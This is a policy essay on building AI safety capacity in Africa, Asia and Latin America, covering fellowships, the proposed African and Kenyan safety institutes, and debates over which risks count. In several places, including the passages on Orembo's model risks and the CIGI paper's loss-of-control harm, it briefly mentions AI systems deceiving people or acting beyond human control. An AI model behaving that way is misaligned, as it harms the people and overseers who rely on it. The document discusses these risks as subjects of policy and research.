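ILINA puts more weight on policy. Its Junior Research Fellowship has a governance track for people from the social sciences and humanities, and a technical track for people who can program. *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* (Abungu) lists twelve weekly classes. The first two cover computers and machine learning, and the next seven cover catastrophic risk, company safety policies, audits, the burden of proof for strict rules, control of compute and data, access to information, and legal liability. The last three teach research methods. Fellows then do a project. This kind of training largely avoids the problem of limited hardware.

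Abungu wrote that his classes would refer most often to the United States and the European Union. The next edition's research topics seem more focused on Africa. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven, starting with African AI policymaking, which includes using evaluation results to advise African governments. The 2026 fellowship offered $5,000, according to the notice *Junior Research Fellowship*. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the programme asked donors for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, which it said would match similar fellowships elsewhere. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal, roughly enough for six such stipends and some travel.

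AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit organisation in Cape Town, has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. From January to April 2026 it also ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a selective programme on how AI systems interact with one another and with people. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) invited applicants at any career stage, from undergraduates to professors, and promised flights from anywhere in the world.

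Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that more than 1,000 people applied to the fellowship and ten took part. The fellows had mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, and GPU time from the cloud company Lambda. One fellow, Omer Abead, built a benchmark to test whether AI agents can judge when it is appropriate to share private information. The acceptance rate of about 1% suggests that places, mentors and money were scarcer than willing candidates, though many of the candidates lived outside Africa.

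South-East Asia has both residential and part-time training. The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship is aimed at people with a record of strong technical research who can move to Singapore. Its current round runs from 21 September to 4 December 2026, according to HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* lists mentors from Oxford, the National University of Singapore, and Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China. TARA teaches an existing technical curriculum on Saturdays in six Asia-Pacific cities, including Manila and Singapore, for people who can't relocate or interrupt their careers. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reported about 75 acceptances for TARA's first round of 2026, with nine places left.

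Applicants can also look outside their region. *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 remote projects in a single round, far more than any regional programme offers. Pivotal, a fellowship in London, offers daily contact with researchers from leading institutions. Harvard University's careers office circulated a notice for it, *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*, which mentions travel support from the United States. An applicant from Lagos would face a longer journey and probably a visa application.

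| Programme | Place and time required | Support for participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISAR | Buenos Aires; 6 months, 20 hours a week | $600 a month and a computing budget | BAISH |
| ILINA Junior Research Fellowship | Mostly remote; weekly seminars for 3 months, then a 4-month project at 20 or more hours a week | $5,000 in total | *Junior Research Fellowship* |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | Cape Town; 3 months | $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights | University of Cape Town |
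| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship | Singapore; about 11 weeks, full time | SGD 5,000 a month, housing, travel and up to $30,000 of compute per project | *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* |
| TARA | Six Asia-Pacific cities; 14 weeks, Saturdays | Weekly teaching close to home | Kyriacos |
| SPAR | Remote; 3 months, part time | A mentor; projects can apply for research costs | *SPAR Spring 2026* |
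| Pivotal | London; 9 weeks, full time | £6,000–£8,000, meals, and help with travel, housing and compute | Harvard University |

Full costs are harder to compare than stipends. If the $77,000 grant paid only for AISAR's first six scholars, each cost about $12,800 for six months at half time. Cape Town budgeted $20,500 per fellow for three months, which is about the same number of working hours. Most of the difference probably comes from Cape Town's higher stipend and from housing and travel, which a programme for local students doesn't need. A group in Nepal works on a smaller scale. Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal* prices a five-week discussion course at $5,527 and three months of mentoring, for three to five projects, at $5,500. Together they cost just over half of Cape Town's budget for one fellow.

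Training at the Cape Town price is not clearly cheaper than hardware. The new university cluster there costs roughly CAD 28,000 (about US$20,500) per expected user. For that sum, a donor can give one researcher a share of the cluster and its support staff for up to three years, or give one newcomer three months of close supervision. The cluster is better value for people who already know what they want to run on it, but few people in a region without senior safety researchers will know that.

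### Training people for other regions' institutions

Critics object that these routes prepare talented people for institutions elsewhere. BAISH accepts this premise. It says it aims to reduce the risk of human extinction, and on Manifund it promises to prepare Argentines for useful positions "be it locally or abroad". If a researcher in London makes a catastrophe less likely, people in Buenos Aires benefit too. ILINA similarly counts places at top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations among its achievements. This reply is coherent if the goal is global safety, but it won't satisfy a ministry that wants its own evaluators.

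AISAR's grant was intended both to train individuals and to encourage local safety research. The scholarship's mentors already work at the University of Buenos Aires, so a successful project can strengthen a group that will still be there after the scholar leaves.

The organisers in Cape Town go further and want to make the city a destination. Their appeal on Manifund cites growing demand for safety researchers at the universities of Cape Town, the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and presents the city as a cheaper base for people who face restrictive visa rules in Britain or the United States. The University of Cape Town's *About the Hub* describes further plans for honours courses in AI safety, workshops in red-teaming and free online courses for partner laboratories across Africa. These plans may matter more for the region than the fellowship, because a university course can admit students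 every year without a new fellowship campaign.

The fellowship's first cohort supports only part of the Cape Town reply. The programme gave a South African organisation experience in running a selective fellowship and introduced foreign researchers to the city, but it trained at most four Africans. Its ten fellows came from eight countries, and six of those countries (China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland) are outside Africa.

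Remote and part-time programmes let people train without moving away, but they don't necessarily give the region more say over the research. At SPAR, mentors propose the projects and applicants choose among them, so a student in Accra can run experiments and publish under her own name on a question that a mentor in another country proposed. ILINA's governance fellows have more room to pick local problems. Like AISAR's scholars, they face a harder problem when the stipend ends and they need a nearby employer that will pay for the same work.

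## The case for building public institutions first

A public institute could employ newly trained researchers who have nowhere nearby to work. People who would build institutions first add that a permanent public body can hold confidential information about an unreleased model and speak for its country. A university group may do equally good research, but it loses people when a grant ends and it can't commit a government to anything.

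The evidence on continuity is fairly strong. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) analysed twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They chose projects with good public documentation, so the twelve are not a census. All of them ran on research grants, company credits or other resources with an end date. None of the access programmes they used renews automatically, so teams have to reapply. A team can therefore test this year's model without knowing whether it will be able to test next year's. Five of the twelve were benchmarking projects, and none of these documented access to a model before its release, so their results arrived after the developer had decided to release it.

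One of the twelve cases suggests that institutions can matter more than hardware. Researchers in Barcelona trained a model on Spanish data and tested it on fetal ultrasound scans from 120 patients at hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. They did all the computing in Spain on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but the paper records no role for them in the design or analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African sites lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority to run the evaluation themselves.

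An institute that tests models needs a legal basis that lets it survive a change of minister and obliges other agencies to answer its requests. It also needs technical staff on permanent salaries, software that puts questions to a model and scores the replies, and machines to run that software. Finally, it needs written agreements with developers about which models it may examine, for how long, and what it may publish. Adan and colleagues found that none of the commercial access programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

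### Eleven African countries out of 41

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed (26.8%) showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. Its researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups, and counted a country as active if they found any one of these. Africa had the lowest average score in this area.

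The test was easy to pass. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, and its framework was a passage in a digital masterplan calling for a future AI strategy that would ensure safety. A country could also pass on the work of non-state groups alone, so fewer than eleven governments may have been active. However, the data run from November 2021 to November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so they exclude South Africa's 2024 AI policy framework, which has a provisional section on safety and security.

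African governments have written a good deal about AI since then. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count 13 countries with an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025, while Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, counts 16 with a strategy in the same month. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that South Africa, Kenya and Morocco give relatively more weight to governance, while Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal concentrate much more on adoption and economic opportunity.

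A strategy alone does not provide staff, but some countries already have laws and public bodies that an institute could build on. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws, and several have teams that respond to computer security incidents. A data protection authority has a legal basis and an office, and a security team has some technical staff. Adding a small AI unit to either would be quicker than passing a law to create a new agency, though the unit would take on its host's priorities.

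### The proposal for an African institute

Segun and colleagues set out a five-point plan for the continent:

1. *Human rights.* Governments would write laws protecting the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms, and communities would take part in decisions about how AI is used.
2. *An African AI Safety Institute.* A dedicated centre would test models, study risks and develop policy.
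3. *Public knowledge.* Schools, universities and civil society groups would teach people how AI works and how to recognise misinformation made with it.
4. *Early warning.* A monitoring system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. Benchmarks in more than 25 African languages would show how well it worked.
5. *An annual forum.* The African Union's 55 member states would meet every year under a mandate of at least ten years, publish a report on the state of AI safety, and draft model regulations.

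The institute would begin by testing models developed in Africa, which is sensible because their developers are easy to reach and the models are probably small enough to test cheaply. It would also help national regulators, represent African priorities abroad, and set up task teams on single problems, such as the manipulation of public opinion. Segun and colleagues want it to obtain advanced computing power later so that it can test frontier models too.

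They name no host country and give no staff numbers, budget or legal form. The legal form may be the hardest to settle. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, but Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance. A continental institute based on it could advise 55 governments but could not order a developer to hand over a model. A national law could give a national institute that power, but most African countries are markets small enough for a developer to ignore.

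The plan's partial answer is collective bargaining. One task of the annual forum would be to negotiate with global technology companies for fairer terms and better safeguards. This may be the most valuable function in the plan, but the forum seems the wrong body for it, because people who meet once a year would struggle to negotiate a contract and then check that the company keeps to it. The permanent institute would be better suited to the task. However, the forum has a political head start because the continental strategy already calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security.

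A public institute may also have to examine its own government's use of AI. Segun and colleagues list state surveillance among Africa's AI risks, and cite activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe who fear the misuse of facial recognition cameras. An institute inside an interior ministry would have little freedom to test those cameras. Some existing institutes in other countries are part of government departments, while others stand outside them.

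Eswatini has started more narrowly, with a centre to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and to reduce dependence on assessments made elsewhere (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). In December 2024, Nigeria's House of Representatives gave a second reading to four consolidated AI bills, one of which would create a national institute for AI and robotic studies. The institute's name suggests an academic body more than a testing laboratory.

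### Does Kenya have an institute?

Kenya has belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes since November 2024. Yet Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Adan and colleagues, by contrast, say "Kenya AISI" has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, and lacks only dedicated compute. The two papers disagree even though Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek helped write both.

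Kenyan policy documents mostly support the earlier paper, since they suggest that a national AI safety institute is planned but does not yet exist. *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that the national AI strategy of March 2025 provided only that the country would "potentially develop" a national AI risk and safety institute. The technology ministry consulted the public on a draft AI policy from 21 July to 4 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry *Kenya*. The Star (2026) reported that under this draft a Kenya AI Safety Institute "will also be created" to check high-risk systems for bias, security and ethical compliance before they are widely used. Techpoint Africa describes it as an independent technical centre for model testing, red-teaming, benchmarking and tracking incidents. In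 September an official of the government's ICT Security Directorate said that the policy was still at the draft validation stage, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy*.

President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, and Thigo represented Kenya when the network was founded. Kenyan staff have since worked on two of the network's joint tests, and about four are named as authors on each report. These people may be the permanent team that Adan and colleagues describe, and the multi-year mandate may be the national strategy, which runs to 2030, but the paper cites no source for either claim. Most likely, Kenya has a seat in the network and a few people doing an institute's work, while the institute had yet to get a formal basis as of September 2026. No budget or staff total for it appears to be public.

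It is also unclear which body would hold the legal powers. Senator Karen Nyamu's AI Bill of 2026 would make a new Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner Kenya's main AI regulator, according to CIO Africa. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes a Cabinet committee established on 30 June 2026, as well as a steering committee, a statutory council and a secretariat proposed in the draft policy. The paper does not mention the safety institute. CIPIT notes that the government's policy and the bill are advancing at the same time and need to fit together. If they don't, Kenya could end up with a regulator that has legal powers but no testers, because the testers all work at an institute without those powers.

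Kenya also has regional ambitions. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported in September that talks on AI safety had gained momentum after Ruto discussed it with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at a summit in Nairobi. A Kenyan institute that also served neighbouring countries would give the continental proposal the host it needs. But those countries would depend on Nairobi unless there was an agreed way for them to share the institute's costs and influence its choice of tests.

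### What Singapore put in place

Singapore has led or co-led all three joint tests that the network has published. In 2024 it made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. A university centre already has researchers and an employer, so the government did not need to create an agency first.

Singapore's testers also used Moonshot, an open-source platform for running tests on language models, and they wrote their own guide for human reviewers and their own program for calculating results. A newcomer could adopt Moonshot instead of writing its own platform, but it would still need staff who know how to adapt the software and machines that can run a large model.

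A testing team need not be large. Adan and colleagues estimate from the order of names that about twelve authors on each of the two later reports came from Singapore. The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity part of one of these tests with about four, as many as Kenya had. Author lists are a rough guide to staff, since they leave out support workers and may include people who contributed little. Still, they suggest that a small country could staff a useful testing team, and that tools and computing power explain more of Singapore's position than headcount does.

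Kenya could copy part of this arrangement by giving the institute's role to a university group that already tests models. Without a regular budget line, the group would have to keep applying for grants, and its future would be as uncertain as that of the twelve projects, despite its official title.

### India, South-East Asia and Brazil

India spread the work across existing organisations. The central office of its AI Safety Institute works with universities and other partners in a hub-and-spoke design, so the institute can draw on a large research community without hiring the researchers. The risk is that partners may treat safety testing as one project among many, which is the problem a standing body is supposed to solve.

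The institute belongs to the safe and trusted AI part of the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet allotted that part about 205 million rupees, less than half of one per cent of what it allotted for computing capacity. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that safety in the Global South is closely tied to "institutional readiness". The budget suggests that his government nonetheless put computing first. India has also stayed outside the international network, which tested models in Hindi and Telugu without the participation of an Indian institute.

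Other governments have preferred networks. The countries of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional association, have agreed on an ASEAN AI Safety Network, and a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began in February 2026. A network costs less than an institute because its members keep their own staff and offices, but this also means it can share only the capacity they already have. ASEAN has an advantage because Singapore is a member and could share its tools and experience with the others. A network spread over several continents would have to find a member that could play the same role, or pay for a central team.

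Brazil has announced an institute of its own, and CEBRI and ITS-Rio, two policy organisations in Rio de Janeiro, have put forward a proposal. The country is well placed to try a national institute because it has AI chips in commercial cloud regions and a market large enough to matter to developers. Announcing an institute is easy, so readers can better judge its progress a year later by whether it has salaried testers, a budget line in the following year's accounts and a published evaluation under its own name.

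### Officials who can negotiate

Public bodies do much of their work in meetings rather than laboratories. Opoku, who founded an index of African AI governance, argues that traditional diplomats often lack the technical knowledge to shape AI negotiations, and that Kenya gained influence by appointing an envoy, Thigo, who had it. He attributes the gap between Kenya and most other African countries to coordination rather than resources. Before becoming envoy, Thigo had joined a 39-member UN advisory body on AI, where he was one of six Africans.

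Kenya's clearest success came in December 2025, when it won adoption of a UN resolution on AI and the environment. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates resisted and forced the removal of references to AI systems' water and energy use. But Opoku lists energy and water among the subjects that the resolution requires a UN report to cover. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both describe a delegation that could get a text through a contested negotiation, work that required no GPUs.

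This success also complicates the case for building institutions first. Opoku attributes it to a new office, but one official, Thigo, was involved at nearly every stage: on the UN advisory body, at the network's founding, and in talks with AI companies. The success may show what one capable official can do with a president's support. If Thigo left, it would become clearer how much of Kenya's influence came from the office.

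Training more officials would make a country less dependent on one person. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit organisation, trains civil servants in Asia in AI governance. Such courses cost far less than an institute, and they can prepare officials in finance, health and justice ministries who will never join one. As with any training, the skills can go unused when people change posts. An official who has learned to read an evaluation report may have moved to an unrelated area, such as fisheries, before a report arrives, unless the ministry has a post that uses the skill.

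Local policy centres can supply some of the missing institutional memory. Segun and colleagues write that universities, civil society and experts living abroad do much of the research and policy work on AI safety in Africa. CIPIT follows Kenya's bills and committees closely enough to notice where they overlap, which a newly appointed official could hardly do alone. Such a centre can brief a delegation and criticise the government afterwards, but it cannot sign an agreement with a developer on the state's behalf, and a developer might refuse to share confidential results with it.

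Experts from a region can also take part through the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, which guarantees a wider spread of countries than the international network has. But members serve in a personal capacity, not for their governments, and the panel assesses existing evidence rather than testing models. If nobody has published evaluations from a region, its experts on the panel will have little local evidence to bring. A national institute could supply some, so the panel makes an institute more useful but does not replace it.

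### An institute without machines or leverage

An institute with no computing power and no leverage over developers may exist only in name. Sceptics can point to Kenya, which signed a declaration on 22 September 2026 with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, covering skills, research, public services, and AI safety and evaluation. Kenya's national broadcaster, KBC, reported in *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration* that the declaration would strengthen the country's ability to take part in evaluating new technologies. However, the two sides announced no funding, computing power, tools or timetable, according to iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*.

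An episode earlier that month shows why leverage matters. Anthropic reported that someone in Kenya had used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous, ahead of the 2027 election. The company found no sign of government involvement and judged that the posts had not reached real users. iAfrica treats the disclosure as a sign of the skills the declaration could help Kenya develop. But while a Kenyan institute that tracked incidents could look for suspicious posts on social media, only the company could see the instructions behind them. Without a law or an agreement requiring disclosure, the institute would learn only what the company chose to publish.

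The lack of computing hardware is a less serious objection. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation and one of Adan and colleagues' twelve cases, used about 20 hours of high-end GPU time for a study of speech recognition in African languages. Even at the $33 an hour implied by Tsado and Lee's figures for African start-ups, that would cost under $700. Some useful work needs no GPU at all. Kenyan researchers used public documents to criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical test questions, for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on expert opinion over stronger evidence. They could propose a better test, but they did not run one. Canada, which is rich and has an institute, has no recorded model runs in the joint tests either. Its staff may have chosen other work, so a lack of hardware does not prove that an institute can do nothing.

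Governments also have some leverage as customers. Kenya's draft policy would create a public register of the AI systems that public bodies use and require impact assessments and independent audits for high-risk ones. A company that wants a contract with the health ministry has a reason to answer the auditor's questions, but much less reason to give the same auditor access to a new frontier model before release, because it could sell that model elsewhere. Governments might get better terms by bargaining together, but no group of African states is known to have tried this yet for access to models.

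The opposite objection is that some groups did well without a state institute. Adan and colleagues give their highest rating for independence to only two of the twelve projects, Sunbird's study and SAfriSenti. SAfriSenti is a collection of over 115,000 tweets in Southern African languages, built by South African universities. Sunbird had a foundation grant, and the universities had their own machines and volunteers. Both teams chose their methods and published freely. They lacked money to continue on a larger scale, which a regular public grant could supply without making them part of the government.

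A new agency is easier to justify when the work involves official powers or secrets, such as auditing a ministry's software or receiving a developer's unpublished test results, than when the aim is simply more research. A country with little money could start with a few testers inside its data protection authority and have them examine the systems its ministries are about to buy. The testers would have a legal basis for their work from the start, and suppliers would need their approval to get paid.

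## The case for settling first which risks count

A few testers inside a data protection authority would need to know what counts as a failure before they ran any tests. People who want to settle that question first say that a region working from a list of risks written elsewhere will become good at measuring the harms that worry people in London or Washington. Harms that nobody measures leave little evidence, so they are unlikely to appear on the next list either.

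In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) divides the dangers of AI into two kinds. *Model risks* come from what a system is capable of, such as deceiving people, helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting beyond human control. *Deployment risks* appear when an institution uses a system on particular people. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language its developers never tested. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, considers model risks legitimate and serious. But she thinks the safety institutes measure these and largely overlook deployment risks.

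### A loan refused in Nairobi

Suppose a lender in Nairobi screens loan applications with a model that a safety institute has tested. The institute's staff asked the model for help with a pathogen, set it to attack a practice network and looked for signs of deception, and the model passed. The lender gives the model each applicant's payslips, bank statements and employment record, and asks for a score.

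A market trader applies for a loan. She has earned a steady income for ten years, but mostly in cash, so she has no payslips and a thin bank record. The model gives her a low score, and the lender turns her down without giving a reason. She can't find an office that would hear an appeal. The lender doesn't notice a problem, because it only sees whether the people it accepted repay their loans. If they do, its figures look good no matter how many reliable traders it has refused.

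The institute's tests could not have caught this, since the model did what the lender asked. An auditor could find the fault by comparing applicants with similar incomes but different paperwork. Better still, the auditor could persuade the lender to make small loans to a random sample of the people it had refused and see how many repaid. In a country where nearly everyone has payslips, the same model with the same instructions might exclude hardly anyone.

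Orembo argues that common safety measures, such as transparency reports and risk tiers, assume working courts, strong data protection authorities and a press that can turn a disclosure into consequences. Where those are weak, publishing the model's test results would not help the trader. A sceptic could fairly say that the banking regulator should deal with the case, because an old-fashioned points table would have refused the trader too, but Orembo's argument would still apply.

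Other African researchers start by asking who is harmed. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) considers whose water cools data centres, who loses their job when a call centre adopts chatbots, and whom states or companies profile.

### What governments said in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the Dialogue gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time (ITU, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). The safety session, on the second day, was about the interoperability and compatibility of approaches, meaning how different countries' rules and tests could work together (UN Web TV, *Thematic discussion 3*). As Orembo points out, this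 framing left little room to discuss what safety should cover.

The fullest record is the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software. Costa Rica's minister, who co-chaired the session, said that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said, because those with the most computing power have more influence over which risks and languages evaluators test. She wanted countries to agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes, incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

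Pakistan's delegate came closest to asking for a new definition. The delegate said that a few states and firms set the benchmarks, that safety depends on language, culture and local conditions, and that countries should develop safety norms under the UN. The delegate added that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess," so the ability to test AI is part of safety.

Other governments from the Global South mixed the two kinds of risk. Brazil wanted humans to keep final control over decisions about credit, jobs, healthcare and public services. Bangladesh listed bias and deepfakes alongside data poisoning and attacks on AI systems, and objected to standards "developed by a few and applied to many". Ethiopia warned that incompatible rules could widen inequalities. South Africa asked for better coordinated and more inclusive governance. Orembo also reports that South Africa demanded frameworks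 that reflect developing countries' realities, but the transcript, which seems to skip part of the statement, does not include this.

France said companies were withdrawing some models as too dangerous for anyone to use, and called for independent evaluation before release. It also raised children's mental health and election disinformation. The British minister described AISI's work on advanced AI and her government's support for AI tools in more than 40 African languages. Neither the United States nor China made a statement in the session.

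The transcript supports Orembo's complaint about who sets the standards much better than it supports a change of priorities. No government asked the others to do less about weapons, deception or loss of control. The consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, provide similar evidence. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The ranking doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, but it suggests that many officials would rather build capacity first and argue about which risks count later.

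Even taking part in the discussion depends on practical matters such as visas. The speaker for the Centre for Responsible AI, at an Indian institute of technology, was standing in for a colleague, Geetha Raju, who could not get a visa at short notice.

### The case for worrying about highly capable AI

Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program in Kenya, thinks poorer countries have more to fear from advanced AI than rich ones do. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, set out the argument for CIGI, a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that perform economically valuable tasks at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. Writing in December 2024, they thought such systems likely within five to ten years. They expect six kinds of harm:

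1. *Economic decline.* Many poorer countries compete through cheap labour. If AI can handle IT support and telephone sales, foreign companies may bring that work home and automate it, and robots could later do the same to factory work.
2. *Worse wars.* Autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers who die, and with it the political cost of starting a war. They also let unskilled fighters carry out attacks that once took skill.
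3. *Lasting dictatorship.* AI makes surveillance and censorship cheap. Police and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas machines under a ruler's control would be less likely to disobey.
4. *Manipulation.* Surveys find more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer countries, and levels of schooling are often lower across the Global South.
5. *Cultural subordination.* Systems built mainly in the West could entrench Western views of the world.
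6. *Loss of control.* Developers have no foolproof way to make the most advanced models act on good values, and failure could cost many lives or even lead to human extinction.

The manipulation argument is the weakest, because someone who tells a survey that they trust AI is not necessarily easier to deceive. The argument about war is stronger. Abungu and colleagues address the objection that armed groups in poor countries could not get such weapons. They reply that outside powers have already been accused of sending drones to the warring sides in Sudan, that fighters can adapt commercial products, and that prices will fall.

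In most of these cases, a capable model does the most damage where courts, regulators or export industries are already weak. Orembo starts from the same weaknesses and differs from the CIGI paper mainly over timing. She focuses on systems already in use, while the paper covers systems that may arrive before the institutions improve. Recent evidence supports the CIGI paper on timing. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lag behind.

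### Danger that arrives from abroad

Some model risks do not depend on local deployment. A pathogen designed with AI and released in Europe could reach Lagos even if no Nigerian agency had ever bought an AI system. The lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report* told the Geneva session that AI may make biological attacks easier, and that laboratory studies and real incidents now show that concerns about frontier risks have merit. A speaker from Beijing-based Concordia AI added that an AI agent's failure in one country could disrupt supply chains or shared infrastructure in another.

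A country can be exposed to a danger it cannot reduce. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* relays the argument that a few countries produce most cutting-edge AI, so coordination among those few would be enough to remove most of the global risk. A finance minister in Accra could add that Ghana would pay the full cost of any contribution to frontier safety but receive only a small share of the benefit. On that view, the rich countries should pay for frontier safety, and Ghana should spend its money on harms that no other country will fix.

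GovAI replies that a broad group of countries becomes more valuable as AI capabilities spread. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) is entirely about the role of Global South countries in governing catastrophic risk. The finance minister's argument also applies less to preparation than to prevention. Disease surveillance and emergency plans protect Ghanaians whatever other governments do, and also help against natural outbreaks.

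### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights group WITNESS, made a milder version of this point in Geneva. He said that the word "safe" tends to make people think of catastrophe, but that the most widespread harm today comes from deepfakes and false claims that real content is fake, which make it hard to know what is real.

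In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. These results are evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from present harms, but they come from two rich countries and don't show how a ministry or a foundation divides its budget.

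The evidence on official agendas is mixed. The second *International AI Safety Report* leaves out bias and privacy, but the UN panel covers human rights, jobs and child safety, and the safety report's lead writer calls the two documents complementary. In Geneva, if anything, the catastrophic risks fared worse. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging, which include human rights and the protection of children but not weapons, deception or loss of control.

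Work on catastrophe is most likely to displace work on present harms in a small team, since six testers who spend the year on cyberattacks cannot also audit a welfare system. Nobody appears to have traced whether funders cut their support for work on present harms when they began paying for work on catastrophe, so the claim that one took money from the other is plausible but unproven.

### One test for both, and one theory

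Bilge Demirköz, a member of the UN panel, told the session that evaluators should examine the model together with its tools, surroundings and users. For the Nairobi lender, that would mean testing the model with the real application forms and the staff's instructions. The same test could address both concerns by showing whether the model misleads the staff and whether it refuses reliable traders.

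In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a theoretical account of how people could lose control of their future without a sudden takeover by machines. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments have less reason to look after them. The losses reinforce one another, because people with less income also have less political influence to protect what they have left.

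This resembles dependency theory, which Latin American economists and sociologists developed in the mid-twentieth century. They argued that countries exporting raw materials and importing technology stay subordinate because others control the technology and the terms of trade. In both accounts, each step can look sensible at the time. A ministry that buys a cheap foreign system saves money this year, but in ten years it may have no staff who could run the service without that system, and the supplier can raise the price.

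Dependency resembles gradual disempowerment, but the two need different remedies. Dependency shifts power to foreign companies and governments, so domestic ownership is a natural answer. Domestic ownership would do little against gradual disempowerment, because a Brazilian-owned system could replace Brazilian clerks as thoroughly as an American-owned one. The theory of gradual disempowerment is also hard to test, because the early stages look like ordinary automation. A region could still track how much offshored work it loses, how often officials overturn automated decisions, and how long a public service could run if its AI supplier withdrew.

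### What each choice would mean for a budget

| Priority | Compute and data | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risks | Access to frontier models and machines for repeated tests | Machine-learning engineers, biologists, security specialists | An institute that can keep secrets and sign agreements with developers |
| Deployment risks | Often an ordinary computer, plus records from lenders and ministries | Statisticians, lawyers, social scientists, speakers of local languages | A regulator that can demand records, an appeals office, civil society groups that collect complaints |
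| Gradual disempowerment | Little compute for monitoring; backup systems for essential services | Economists and specialists in public administration | A statistics office, and purchasing rules that keep trained staff in place |

Orembo's proposal covers the first two rows. Like Segun and colleagues, she wants an African institute that could test frontier systems. She also wants to involve civil society groups because they often see harm before it appears in official reports.

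Someone still has to choose which risks count, and views within a region usually differ. A Fudan University report says the Global South is unlikely to form a single bloc soon, and expects looser cooperation on particular issues such as affordable computing power, open models and local-language data. Governments may also leave their own surveillance off the list, so a list that ministers draw up alone could miss some of the harms Orembo has in mind. Countries cannot count on the UN to settle the matter either, because the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting.

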